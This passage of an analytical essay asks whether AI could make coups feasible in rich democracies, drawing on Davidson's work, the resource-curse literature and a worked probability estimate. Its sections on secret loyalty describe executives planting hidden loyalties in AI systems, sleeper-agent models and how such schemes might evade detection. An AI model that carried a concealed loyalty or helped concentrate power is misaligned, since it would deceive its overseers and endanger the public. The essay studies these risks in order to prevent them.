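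Officials may be easier to replace, because much of their work doesn't require a robot. Davidson and colleagues imagine a popular president who deploys AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it prioritise presidential directives, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media protest, but the courts allow the deployment. Opponents could run their own AI systems, but Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that those systems could only analyse and recommend, and would have no legal authority to issue a permit or freeze a bank account.

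### Open loyalty to one person

An AI system has singular loyalty if it puts obedience to one person or a small group above the law and the institution it serves. A president or company head could want this without planning a coup, because both have everyday reasons to prefer staff who do as they are told.

Davidson and colleagues give an example in which the armed forces are rushing to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival country rises. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to rely on the robots' obedience. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. This omission becomes harmful when the head of state gives an illegal order.

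Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution clearly aims to limit the president's control over the military. But its drafters did not foresee a robot army, and he could not be confident that the text rules out one that obeys only the president. Existing military AI sets no precedent for refusing illegal orders, because designers build it to follow instructions and leave the human operators responsible for staying within the law.

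Davidson and colleagues recommend building machines that refuse illegal orders. They also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising.

Some AI developers have already written similar rules for their general-purpose models. Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The company gives much the same reason as Davidson, that seizures of power used to need the cooperation of many people. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, has ruled out using them for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life.

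Machines that reliably kept to such rules could protect a democracy better than soldiers do. In the imaginary army of ten units, five units of machines that always refused would stop any coup, as five units of principled officers would. A false radio announcement that the coup had already won would not affect the machines. Whether the second premise is true therefore depends partly on people's choices, because automation could make coups either harder or easier.

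A company's rules for its public models do not bind an army. Anthropic wrote its constitution for the models it offers generally, and says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit that constitution. Governments can also pressure a supplier. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI, which said its own terms kept similar limits, reached an agreement with the Pentagon within a day.

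That dispute was about the uses of a general-purpose model, and nobody in it was planning a coup. But it supports Davidson's earlier worry, raised on AXRP, that companies would be in a weak position if the executive demanded AI without guardrails. If a company refuses, the government can look for another supplier, just as the Chilean plotters replaced commanders who would not join them.

A machine that follows the law still has to work out what the law is. Yoon declared martial law using a power that South Korea's constitution gives the president, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule against him. A machine deployed outside the National Assembly would have had minutes to decide whether its orders were lawful. Davidson suggested that AI could act on its prediction of how the supreme court would rule if the judges were acting in good faith. The good-faith condition is needed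 because machines that always deferred to the judges would let the judges stage a coup.

Plotters could also exploit the wording of the law. Davidson and colleagues worry that a leader could use expert AI advisers to search for a loophole that human officers would dismiss but that an AI system that applies the law literally would accept.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the opposite concern, that an army of perfectly law-abiding machines might have stopped the British colonies that became the United States from illegally breaking away. Davidson conceded that he had not thought much about how much good breaking the law has done. He expects that automating the army will settle such questions in advance, even if nobody intends it to, because the machines will behave in some way when a crisis comes.

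### Secret loyalty

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely person to create one. If AI does most of the company's research, the executive could have one generation of systems build the loyalty into the next, with few employees able to notice. An army might test its new weapons carefully and still miss a loyalty that began years earlier inside the company. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, though in early 2025 Davidson and his colleagues considered such deception basic and easy to detect.

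Davidson sees serious obstacles. He told AXRP that somebody might invent a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the model and expose the scheme. The company would also have to hide its training records and keep the secret from employees with good tools for examining the model. He thinks that if an executive asked an AI for advice before AI becomes extremely capable, it might say that the plan would probably be discovered.

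Another deterrent, Filan suggested, is that an executive who knows how to build an AI with hidden goals ought to wonder whether it also has hidden goals of its own, in which case the coup would hand power to the AI. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could have better tests than any outsider and might reasonably trust the results. But he accepted that a plotter would want to get the AI into the armed forces faster than rival companies' systems, and that an executive who feared losing control of it would hesitate to rush it.

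Davidson's most practical doubt is whether a company's AI could secretly make an automated army loyal to one person. He does not expect one general-purpose model to control every drone, and he calls the robot that replaces a human soldier one for one a simplification. A real automated army would have hundreds of AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment. The company's AI would have to help build this loyalty into all of them while contractors reviewed the designs and a military worried about Chinese spies looked for that sort of tampering. Davidson does not know how hard this would be, but thinks it might be impossible.

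These obstacles hardly affect a president, who could argue for control of the machines openly and call it legitimate.

### Whether opponents would have comparable AI

Davidson and colleagues agree that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had equally powerful AI. But they expect access to become more concentrated, partly because training the most advanced models is becoming too expensive for most organisations. Governments may also merge the leading projects in the name of national security.

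The third reason is that AI research may speed up sharply once AI can do it. Davidson gives a 40 per cent chance that the first four months after full automation would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A company with a four-month lead would then be as far ahead of its rivals as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a 2019 model that often failed to write a coherent page.

Access could also narrow inside a company. Many employees can use its best models today because they need them for their work. If AI took over the research, the company might restrict the most dangerous abilities to a few senior people, and anyone would find it hard to refuse the chief executive access.

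Davidson and his co-authors also report opposing evidence, which they find weaker. A dataset of the most expensive models to train includes models from four groups between 2000 and 2020, and from more than twenty since. Latecomers can sometimes catch up cheaply, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and someone may steal a leading model. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that the burst of rapid progress might stall or never come, and that strong commercial competition would keep very capable models available to ordinary customers.

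Anthropic's handling of a model called Claude Mythos in 2026 is evidence for both sides. The company judged the model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. At first only Anthropic's staff and a small group of customers could use it. Then the company gave access to organisations that run important systems, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix the weaknesses before attackers found them. The public therefore had weaker AI than a group chosen by a single private company, but that group was much larger than a circle of plotters and used the model for defence.

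Davidson and colleagues propose making this kind of sharing a rule, so that a company's board, many of its employees, outside auditors and legislators from more than one party get the same access as the chief executive and the head of state. If a capability is too dangerous to share, these people should at least be able to see how others use it.

They also want armed forces to buy AI from several independent suppliers. Davidson told AXRP that two companies could check each other's systems for secret loyalties, or that one company's AI could steer a robot while another's had the power to shut it down. Suppose each company's system has a 5 per cent chance of a secret loyalty. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both systems are compromised is 0.25 per cent. But if both companies used the same AI to design their systems, one secret loyalty could spread to both, and the chance that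 both are compromised would be close to 5 per cent.

Having several suppliers offers much less protection against a president, who can drop any that refuses. Equal access to AI is similarly limited, because a president's critics might have AI as good as the government's and still be unable to install it on the army's robots.

The third premise therefore matters most for a coup by a company. Even in that case, Davidson thinks it far from clear that exclusive access would be enough by itself. The plotter would most obviously use it to get advice on how to place loyal systems in the government and the army. A plotter who didn't do this would have to build a private force quickly and in secret, which depends on what Davidson called the "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligent AI.

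### Whether a tenth of the army would be enough

Filan supposed that a plotter would need most of the army's AI systems to share the same loyalty, but Davidson told AXRP that 10 per cent would be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a chaotic constitutional crisis. Under Singh's theory, a minority of a human army can also win if everyone else stands aside.

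The result depends on the other 90 per cent of units doing nothing. If all units are equally strong, the plotter is outnumbered once more than one in nine of the others fight back.

Designers could produce those idle machines while trying to prevent coups. A machine that refuses to take part in a coup will stay where it is, which is what a plotter with a loyal tenth needs. To defeat the coup, it would have to fight for the lawful government, so it would need a way to tell which side that was. Many people would be uneasy about an army of machines that could decide for itself to attack people it believed were usurpers.

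If the army had automated only in part, the other 90 per cent might also be human. In 1920 German officers would not defend Berlin because they refused to fire on fellow soldiers. They might have been willing to fire on robots. If so, soldiers would have one less reason to stand aside when a plotter relied on machines.

Davidson and colleagues support the premise with three coups by very small forces: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981. The Gabonese coup is a poor example. They date it to 1963 and call it successful, but it took place in February 1964. It failed under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule because French troops, a stronger force, intervened and restored President Léon M'ba within about two days.

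The other two succeeded, but both were in poor countries whose soldiers were used to coups. Dahomey's army had already taken power in 1963 and 1965, and Ghana's in 1966, 1972 and 1979. Soldiers with that history, which Denmark's soldiers lack, have good reason to expect the next coup to succeed and to keep out of its way. In Spain, which was far richer, Tejero had more men than the plotters in any of the three African cases, but he failed because most of the army did not join him.

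The premise can still hold without these precedents. Human soldiers stand aside when they expect the coup to win, but machines might do so because their design or orders required it. A president who could not get the machines to attack anyone might still be able to order them to stay in their depots.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that nobody should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. In one version, junior officers each command a small group of machines, so a general can reach a large force only through human subordinates. In another, several people must approve any order to a large group, and perhaps a court can veto it. Both versions deliberately restore the need for cooperation. The risk of a coup using the planned US command will therefore depend more on how many officers must pass on or approve an order than on how many drones it has.

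### What the premises do to the five explanations

The premises do not affect all five explanations of the rarity of coups equally.

| Premise | Explanations it would weaken | Explanations it would leave standing |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces soldiers and officials | Complex economy, as far as it depends on officials | Smaller gain in a rich country; soldiers' expectations and officers' norm, if the machines have equivalent rules |
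| The replacements obey one person | Soldiers' expectations; officers' norm | Smaller gain; complex economy, while it needs human workers |
| Opponents lack comparable AI | Elections as a cheaper route, if a ruler uses the advantage to keep winning them | Smaller gain; officers' norm, while the officers are human |
| Part of the army is enough | Soldiers' expectations; officers' norm, at an earlier stage of automation | Smaller gain; complex economy |

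Elections protect against coups less than the table suggests. In the earlier example, a party with a 45 per cent chance of winning an honest election preferred to wait when a coup had a 60 per cent chance of success. It would prefer the coup if that chance rose to just over 63 per cent, and all four premises could raise it. Elections would then restrain only people who care about winning legitimately or who expect to win anyway.

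None of the premises implies that AI would make seizing power more rewarding, so any protection that rich countries get from plotters having less to gain would remain. But AI could put more people in a position to attempt a coup. Until now, the head of a technology company has not been in that position, however much he or she might have wanted power.

The complex economy would be the last obstacle to overcome, because a plotter who had automated only the army could still face a strike like the one that defeated Kapp.

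## Whether wealth would still protect a democracy that no longer needs its workers

The studies that link high incomes to an absence of coups cover economies in which people did most of the work. Przeworski and Limongi left out the states most dependent on oil, so their income threshold is based on countries that grew rich mainly through their citizens' labour. A heavily automated country might have several times today's US income per head while most of its adults earned little from work. Past regressions are a poor guide to such a country's risk of a coup, because income and the value of people's work rose together in nearly all the countries they cover.

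### Why governments bargain with workers and taxpayers

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained democracy as a bargain. A small elite rules, but the rest of the population can occasionally threaten a revolution. The elite can promise to share more of its income, but people know it may break that promise once the threat has passed. Giving everyone the vote is harder to reverse, so it makes the promise believable.

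*The Political Resource Curse*, by Wiens, Poast and Clark, presents a related theory about taxes. In this theory, a ruler who needs revenue from people who can move their businesses abroad or hide their earnings has to promise policies they like to get them to pay. Institutions that let citizens hold the ruler to account make that promise credible. A ruler with another source of money has less need to bargain. If a government got 80 per cent of its revenue from people's work, a strike by half of them would cut its revenue by 40 per cent. If only 10 per cent came from work, the same strike would cut it by 5 per cent.

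Some experimental evidence supports this. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, describes a study of 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, in which a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor public officials more and a "windfall" treatment did not. But villagers monitoring local officials is very different from a nation restraining its government.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the theory to AI in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power through votes or revolt. AI that replaces labour would remove the financial reason, and Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse". They compare it to the situation in rentier states, which live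 mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it will keep improving, cannot run out, and could replace the people who administer and defend the state.

80,000 Hours makes a similar argument and adds that elections might continue but matter less, because so much could change between them.

A government can neglect its citizens without a coup, but Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also covers coups, which the elite may support if democracy taxes it heavily. Suppose business owners receive 20 units of a national income of 100 and pay 30 per cent in tax, which leaves them 14. A coup would abolish the tax, but strikes and disorder would halve their pre-tax income to 10, so they prefer democracy. Now suppose machines do most of the work. The owners receive 70 units, and voters who have lost their wages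 raise the tax to 50 per cent, which leaves the owners 35. A coup would cost them only a tenth of their pre-tax income, because machines don't strike, and they would keep 63. Voters could remove the owners' incentive for a coup by cutting the tax to 10 per cent, but that would raise only 7 units for everyone else.

Automation could therefore strengthen the motive for a coup and also replace the people who might refuse to help with one. The numbers are invented, and real owners would disagree among themselves, but the example shows how a country could grow richer while the gain from overthrowing its democracy also grew.

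### What oil does to coups

Oil states are the nearest existing test, because their income depends little on their citizens' labour. Ross reviewed a literature of hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that petroleum makes dictatorships last longer. One analysis he cites combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no dictatorship with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico successfully became a democracy.

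Sceptics have suggested that the causation might be reversed, with dictators choosing to pump more oil. Ross answers that bad government puts investors off. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries do, so if oil had no effect on politics, dictatorships should produce less of it. Sceptics have a better case on short-term changes, since several studies found that a rise or fall in a country's oil income did not make it more or less democratic. Ross thinks both sides may be right, because a ruler may need years of high revenue to build a lasting system of patronage.

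This evidence doesn't show whether oil protects dictators from voters or from rival autocrats. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2015) tested the two separately in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, using 4,138 country-years of dictatorship in 114 countries from 1947 to 2007. In an average year, 2.4 per cent of the dictatorships gave way to another dictatorship and 2.2 per cent to a democracy. When a country's oil income rose, its rulers became less likely to lose power to rival autocrats, but the chance of a transition to democracy didn't change. Military spending also rose, which suggests that rulers were buying the army's support.

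In one model by Wright and colleagues, a rise of two standard deviations in oil income cut by 4 percentage points the annual risk that a new dictatorship would replace the existing one. That can't be true of a typical dictatorship, whose risk was only 2.4 per cent. Oil income varied much less within countries than between them. For a rise that would be large within a single country, the estimate implies a fall in risk of about 1.6 points.

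*How oil helps dictatorships survive* (Good Authority, 2014), by the same three political scientists, contrasts oil-rich Malaysia, which had never had a coup, with Thailand, which had just had its twelfth successful one. It also contrasts oil-rich Gabon, which had a single long-lived regime, with the unstable Central African Republic. Gabon's army overthrew that regime in 2023, so oil at most delayed a coup there.

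*Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* (Brausmann and Grieg, 2023) similarly found that a giant oil or gas discovery reduced an autocrat's hazard of losing power by 30 to 50 per cent.

The location of the oil matters too. *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?* (Nordvik 2019) found that oil price shocks made coups more likely in countries that produced mainly on land and less likely in those that produced mainly at sea. An earlier version (Nordvik 2014), which covered 172 countries from 1900 to 2012, reached a similar result. Nordvik thinks the likely reason is that governments build up their armies when their oil is on land, and a large army can turn against the leader who paid for it. This is plausible, since rebels can capture a well on land more easily than a platform at sea. But Gassebner and colleagues found no robust link between coups and the size of the armed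 forces, so Nordvik's explanation is less certain than his main result.

Timing could explain some of the remaining disagreement. In *Oil discovery, oil production, and coups d'état*, Langø, Bell and Wolford (2022) studied a global sample of states from 1980 to 2010. Once oil was flowing, it made power more valuable but also gave the government the means to protect itself, and the two effects offset each other. Between the discovery and the first revenue, coup attempts were unusually likely, because plotters had a reason to strike before the government could use the money against them. Those attempts were likely to fail, which is consistent with the lower rate of overthrow in Brausmann and Grieg, although in their model a discovery makes opponents wait.

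The evidence shows that oil mainly keeps existing rulers in place. Oil has no consistent effect on coup attempts, which become more likely when it leads to a larger army or when plotters expect to be weaker later.

### Norway and other democracies with oil

Nearly all of that evidence is about dictatorships. Ross found some studies in which oil made democracies more stable and others in which it made no difference. A smaller group of studies suggests that oil stabilizes rich democracies with strong institutions and endangers those that are poorer or have weaker institutions.

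Wiens and colleagues examined 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They found that greater dependence on natural resources made dictatorships less likely to become democracies but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Caselli and Tesei, in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes and Political Stability*, also found no effect on democracies. But Wiens and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect, because their data include only 72 changes from democracy to dictatorship and few democracies have depended heavily on oil.

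They argue that the order of events matters. Voters who already have a free press, courts and a parliament when oil money arrives can control how the government spends it. Norway is the usual example. When it found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and had a capable and fairly honest civil service. It put much of the proceeds into a public fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. The United States, Canada and Britain were also established democracies before they discovered huge reserves.

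New democracies may be in more danger. In the theoretical model in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010), an elite may build a strong army to repress the public, and this army then threatens any democracy that follows until the new government reforms it. According to NBER's summary of the paper, resource wealth may make coups against emerging democracies more likely. Venezuela, Davidson's main example of an executive takeover, had oil long before its democracy began in 1958.

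Norway is an encouraging example for today's rich democracies because it had its institutions before its oil income, as they would have theirs before income from AI. But it is a weak test, because the Norwegian state still depends on people who work and pay taxes. Drago and Laine put oil at about 30 per cent of its revenue. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining and has a long history of authoritarian rule and conflict, so the share of revenue doesn't decide the outcome. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference. Norway's oil is also offshore, and Nordvik found that offshore oil tends to prevent coups.

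Resource money can help elected leaders stay in office without ending democracy. Ross cites seven studies of regions and towns, in places including Brazil, India and the United States, which all found that windfalls kept elected officials in office longer. In Brazil the advantage lasted only one election. A president with a similar advantage might simply win again, but Svolik's data link natural resources to executive takeovers in new democracies.

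### Where AI differs from oil

Oil states still need human soldiers, which is why Nordvik could find armies that turned on their leaders. If machines loyal to the ruler replaced those soldiers, the ruler could spend freely on defence without creating a rival. AI wealth would then protect existing rulers as oil wealth does, but with much less danger from generals. In a democracy, a takeover by the president would therefore be a greater concern than a military coup.

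Rulers in oil states also have to worry about revolt. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country received a little over $8,000 per head a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, still had 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that a credible threat of revolt pushes rulers like Oman's to share the money. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and armed drones to make such threats much less credible.

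The army might be most dangerous before it is automated. Officers who learn that machines will replace them in five years are in much the same position as plotters who learn that a government has found oil but has not yet sold any. Langø and his co-authors' results suggest that some officers might attempt a coup before they are replaced and that most would fail, although their sample provides little evidence about rich democracies.

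Who receives the income may matter even more. Ross reports that between 1960 and 1979, dictatorships with oil were as likely to become democracies as those without it, but after 1979 those without it were almost three times as likely to do so. By then, most oil-rich developing countries had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies, which gave their leaders far more access to the money. Ross also cites a study of five former Soviet republics, which found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry.

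Private companies own most of the leading AI systems today, so this part of the analogy favours democracy as long as the president doesn't gain ownership of them. A government that merged the leading projects would come close to repeating what the oil states did in the 1970s, when they nationalised their oil industries. Private ownership is also risky, because a company that provided most of the state's revenue could bargain with the government as taxpayers once did.

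That situation is still some way off. Taxes on all companies provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and 80,000 Hours points out that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. Competition could also lower the price of AI and pass much of the gain to customers. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* recommends stronger unions, tougher competition policy and a tax system that does not favour machines over employees. Taxing machines more and wages less would save some jobs, but it would also make the government less dependent on workers for revenue, which weakens them under the bargaining theory.

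Drago and Laine accept that incentives do not fully determine how a society behaves, because cultures and institutions change slowly. Rich democracies might keep their habits for decades after the economic reason for them had gone. Nobody knows how long those habits would last, since every rich democracy so far has needed its people.

### Wealth as exposure to AI

Even if strong institutions outlast the need for workers, wealth could add to the danger of a coup by bringing advanced AI to a country sooner. Automation becomes profitable first where wages are high. At a cost of $18 an hour, Davidson and colleagues' rough figure, a humanoid robot could save money in Norway but not in Niger. Rich countries can also afford to automate their armies and ministries earlier.

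A rich democracy with better institutions could still face a higher risk of a coup than a poorer one if somebody there were more likely to control machines capable of seizing the state. For example, the chance that somebody controls such machines in a given year might be 50 per cent in the rich democracy and 5 per cent in the poorer one. If the chance of a successful coup in such a year were 0.2 per cent in the rich democracy and 1 per cent in the poorer one, their overall annual risks would be 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent. The rich democracy would face twice the risk even though its institutions were five times as good at preventing a coup. A researcher who collected data in those years would find that higher income went with more coups.

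Income per head is only a rough guide to a country's exposure to AI-enabled coups. Davidson and colleagues name the United States as the current leader in frontier AI development and China as a possible successor, and China is neither a democracy nor especially rich per person. Norway and Switzerland are richer than most countries but do not lead in building frontier models. Buying these models could still expose them, particularly if a foreign supplier had built a secret loyalty into the software. Ukraine, which is much poorer, is automating its army because it is at war.

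The United States has both old institutions and the companies that build the most capable AI systems, so the two effects of wealth conflict most there. A coup there could also do the most damage. Davidson and colleagues argue that very rapid AI progress might make the leading country so dominant that whoever seized power there could then control the rest of the world.

If that did not happen, rich countries' extra exposure might be temporary. Once the same machines were cheap enough to be equally common in both imaginary democracies, say with a 50 per cent chance in each, the rich country's hazard would still be 0.1 per cent a year, but the poorer country's would have risen to 0.5 per cent.

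## How much weight the historical rate keeps

The coup record of rich democracies keeps its value as evidence unless AI affects whatever has made coups rare there. If AI does, the record loses much of its value, just as a river's flood record becomes much less useful after somebody builds a dam upstream.

### When a past rate carries over

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why such changes are easy to miss when a rate depends on people's decisions. Unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and some economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by raising inflation. Lucas objected that workers and employers would come to expect the higher inflation and allow for it when they agreed wages, so unemployment would stop falling. The old relationship would no longer hold because people had responded to the policy based on it. Economists call this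 argument the Lucas critique.

The historical coup rate depends on decisions people made under past conditions. A colonel who stays in barracks because his soldiers would refuse to march may decide differently once he commands machines. Legislators who foresee this may change the rules on who commands the machines. These possible changes are a reason to distrust the historical rate, but they do not imply that the new rate will be higher.

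*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim 2014) sets out more exactly when a finding from one population applies to another. In its main example, researchers run a trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. Suppose the treatment helps 10 per cent of younger people and 40 per cent of older people. If 70 per cent of people in Los Angeles are young, it helps 19 per cent of people there. If only 40 per cent of New Yorkers are young, it should help 28 per cent of them. The prediction is right only if people of the same age respond the same way in both cities.

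Now suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and that skills have no effect on the treatment but tend to vary with age. The two cities have different scores. The Los Angeles result needs adjusting if New Yorkers are older, but not if they simply learn languages at a younger age. The scores look the same in both cases, so the researchers need to know why they differ between the cities. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that statistics alone cannot justify carrying a result over.

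Treisman adjusted similarly for income, age and other characteristics when he estimated the risk to American democracy. He says such forecasts hold only if "current trends and mechanisms persist". Like the language scores, income may be a stand-in for something else, such as an economy's need for willing workers.

For a coup to succeed, somebody must want power, think the attempt worth the risk and get enough help. AI could change the risk and the amount of help required, but there is no obvious reason it would change how many people want power. If researchers had measured each of these separately, they could keep the old figure for ambition and replace the other two, but nobody has a count of the people in rich democracies who would seize power if they could.

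People who fear AI-enabled coups also have to assume that some of what was true in the past will remain true. Davidson's observation that military coups have been common where people could get away with them is relevant only if people stay about as ambitious as they were. Pearl and Bareinboim note that if every mechanism might differ between two populations, nothing learned in one applies to the other. Someone who argued that AI changes everything about politics would therefore have to stop relying on Singh's theory of coups as well as on the record of rich democracies.

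### Attempts and successes

The coup lists separate attempts from successes. Worldwide, there have been about four attempts per hundred country-years, and about half succeeded. Democracies above the Argentine income line have had two known attempts in about 1,900 country-years, and both failed. Their rate of attempts is roughly a fortieth of the world rate.

Two failed attempts are too few to show that coups in rich democracies usually fail. Even if 78 per cent of attempts there succeeded, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of both failing. Nearly all the evidence that these countries are safe therefore comes from the rarity of attempts, which could mean that few people want to seize power or that those who do expect to fail.

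If fear of failure deters potential plotters, a higher chance of success would increase the number of attempts as well as the share that succeed. Suppose a country has a 0.1 per cent chance of an attempt each year, and 5 per cent of attempts succeed. The chance of a successful coup is then 0.005 per cent a year. If the success rate rose tenfold, to 50 per cent, and attempts became ten times as common in response, the chance of a successful coup would be a hundred times as high, at 0.5 per cent a year.

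*Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups and self-coups, provides some evidence that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether people attempt a coup. It uses one equation for whether an attempt takes place and another for whether it succeeds, and the two have to be linked because plotters choose when to act. Officers who think a coup is hopeless rarely try one, so the worldwide success rate of about half is probably much higher than the average officer's chance would be.

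More selective plotters might also explain a trend in Powell and Thyne's data. Coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with 12 successes in 1963 and another 12 in 1966. By 2016 both attempts and successes had become rarer, but the share of attempts that succeeded had risen, according to Marginal Revolution's *Coups are less frequent these days, but more likely to succeed* (2016). Plotters who chose more carefully when to act would make fewer attempts and succeed in a larger share of them.

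In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), Powell analyzed both coup attempts and their outcomes worldwide from 1961 to 2000. He tested two forms of coup-proofing: setting up rival armed forces, and giving the army more money and equipment, which should make soldiers less willing to rebel but more likely to win if they do. Both deterred coups, and the characteristics of the military seemed to matter far more than the economy.

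If Powell is right, coups depend on whether soldiers want to rebel and whether they can. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove one common motive for a military coup, because machines have no grievances about pay. But if one person commanded all the machines, there would be no rival forces to stop that person.

Other results make this less certain. Gassebner and colleagues found no robust link between coups and either military budgets or coup-proofing. Curtis Bell found that democracy affects whether coups succeed but not how often people attempt them. This is hard to reconcile with plotters who weigh their odds carefully, since they should attempt fewer coups in democracies if democracy makes failure more likely. All these studies cover mostly poorer countries, so none can show how many people in a rich democracy would try to seize power if their odds improved.

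### Earlier changes in armies

Americans have worried before that a change in their armed forces would lead to tyranny. In 1784 Congress cut the army to 80 privates and a few officers, partly because many politicians distrusted standing armies. Three years later, James Madison told the Constitutional Convention that liberty would not long be safe alongside a standing army and an overgrown executive. The United States now has about 1.3 million active-duty troops and a far more powerful presidency than the one Madison helped design, but the army has never overthrown the government.

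Rich democracies have also stayed almost free of coups despite changes that might have made plotting easier. The United States ended conscription in 1973, France in 2001 and Germany in 2011. Conscripts helped defeat the Algiers revolt of 1961, but France has had no coup since it ended conscription. American forces shrank from about 3.5 million people in 1968 to 1.3 million today and came to rely more on aircraft, missiles and drones. Governments also became able to collect telephone records and messages on a scale that no secret police force could have managed in the 1950s.

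Institutions adapted during those decades too. After the attack on the Capitol in 2021, for example, Congress rewrote the rules for counting presidential votes, making it harder for legislators to object to a state's result. Democracies may change their laws before they automate their armies.

This history is the best case for keeping the old rate. Someone could have told a convincing but wrong story about how each change would lead to a coup. People also tend to give such stories too much weight. In one experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave volunteers short descriptions of people. They told one group that the descriptions were drawn from a set describing 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that the numbers were reversed. Both groups gave almost the same probabilities that a given person was an engineer, because they judged how well the description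 fitted an engineer and largely ignored how many engineers there were.

A detailed account of a company head who corrupts an army's software could mislead people in the same way. Each added detail may make the account more convincing, but it also makes the account less likely to be true, because one more thing has to happen.

Treisman's results add some evidence for simple forecasts based on history. He compared his models with those of Morgan and colleagues, who used machine learning and about 450 variables. Their lists of the countries most at risk included six of the eleven democracies that declined in 2019 and 2020, while his much simpler models identified eight. A difference of two countries could easily be luck, but the extra variables evidently did not help much.

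However, none of the earlier changes removed the need for human soldiers. Volunteers can refuse an order just as conscripts can, and so can the people who operate drones or read intercepted messages. If a plotter needed a tenth of the American armed forces, their reduction from 3.5 million to 1.3 million people would have cut the number required from 350,000 to 130,000. So if the need for cooperation prevents coups, we would expect few coups throughout this period.

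The record is also too small to show even a fairly large increase in risk. Spain's was the only known attempt in the first 1,000 or so country-years above the income line, a rate of 0.1 per cent a year. Turkey's was the only one in the next 910, after 1999. If the rate had tripled after 1999, those 910 country-years would have brought 2.7 attempts on average, but there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of seeing no more than one.

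Madison's mistake is a good reason to be wary of confident predictions about armies and liberty. But the standing army he feared was made up of people, many of whom would probably have refused to help a tyrant.

### A worked estimate

The two views can be combined in one formula:

P = dca + (1 − dc)b.

P is the probability that somebody successfully seizes power in a given rich democracy over the next decade. The other letters stand for:

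- d, the chance that AI removes the need for cooperation during the decade
- c, the chance that this need was the binding constraint, meaning that people would have seized power much more often without it
- a, the chance of a successful seizure during the decade if AI removes the need and it was the binding constraint
- b, the old rate per decade

The product dc is the chance that AI removes what was preventing coups. If it does, the probability of a seizure is a. If it does not, the old rate still applies, including when AI removes the need for cooperation but something else, such as a lack of ambition, had been preventing coups.

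As an illustration, let d be 0.3, c be 0.7, a be 0.2 and b be 0.002. Then dc is 0.21, and

P = 0.21 × 0.2 + 0.79 × 0.002 = 0.042 + 0.0016,

or about 4.4 per cent. That is about 22 times the old rate, although the example gives AI only a 30 per cent chance of removing the need for cooperation.

The inputs are guesses. The value of a is close to the 23 per cent risk that would build up over five years if the need disappeared halfway through the decade and the country then had a 5 per cent risk each year. The table shows how P changes when only one input changes.

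| Input changed | Low value | P | High value | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d: AI removes the need for cooperation | 0.05 | 0.9% | 0.8 | 11.3% |
| c: the need was the binding constraint | 0.2 | 1.4% | 0.95 | 5.8% |
| a: a seizure succeeds once the need has gone | 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.5 | 10.7% |
| b: the old rate per decade | 0 | 4.2% | 0.016 | 5.5% |

The historical rate, b, affects P the least. Its higher value, 1.6 per cent, is the upper bound for successful coups based on 1,900 independent country-years. Setting b to zero, which might represent law-abiding AI systems making coups impossible in every other case, lowers P only to 4.2 per cent.

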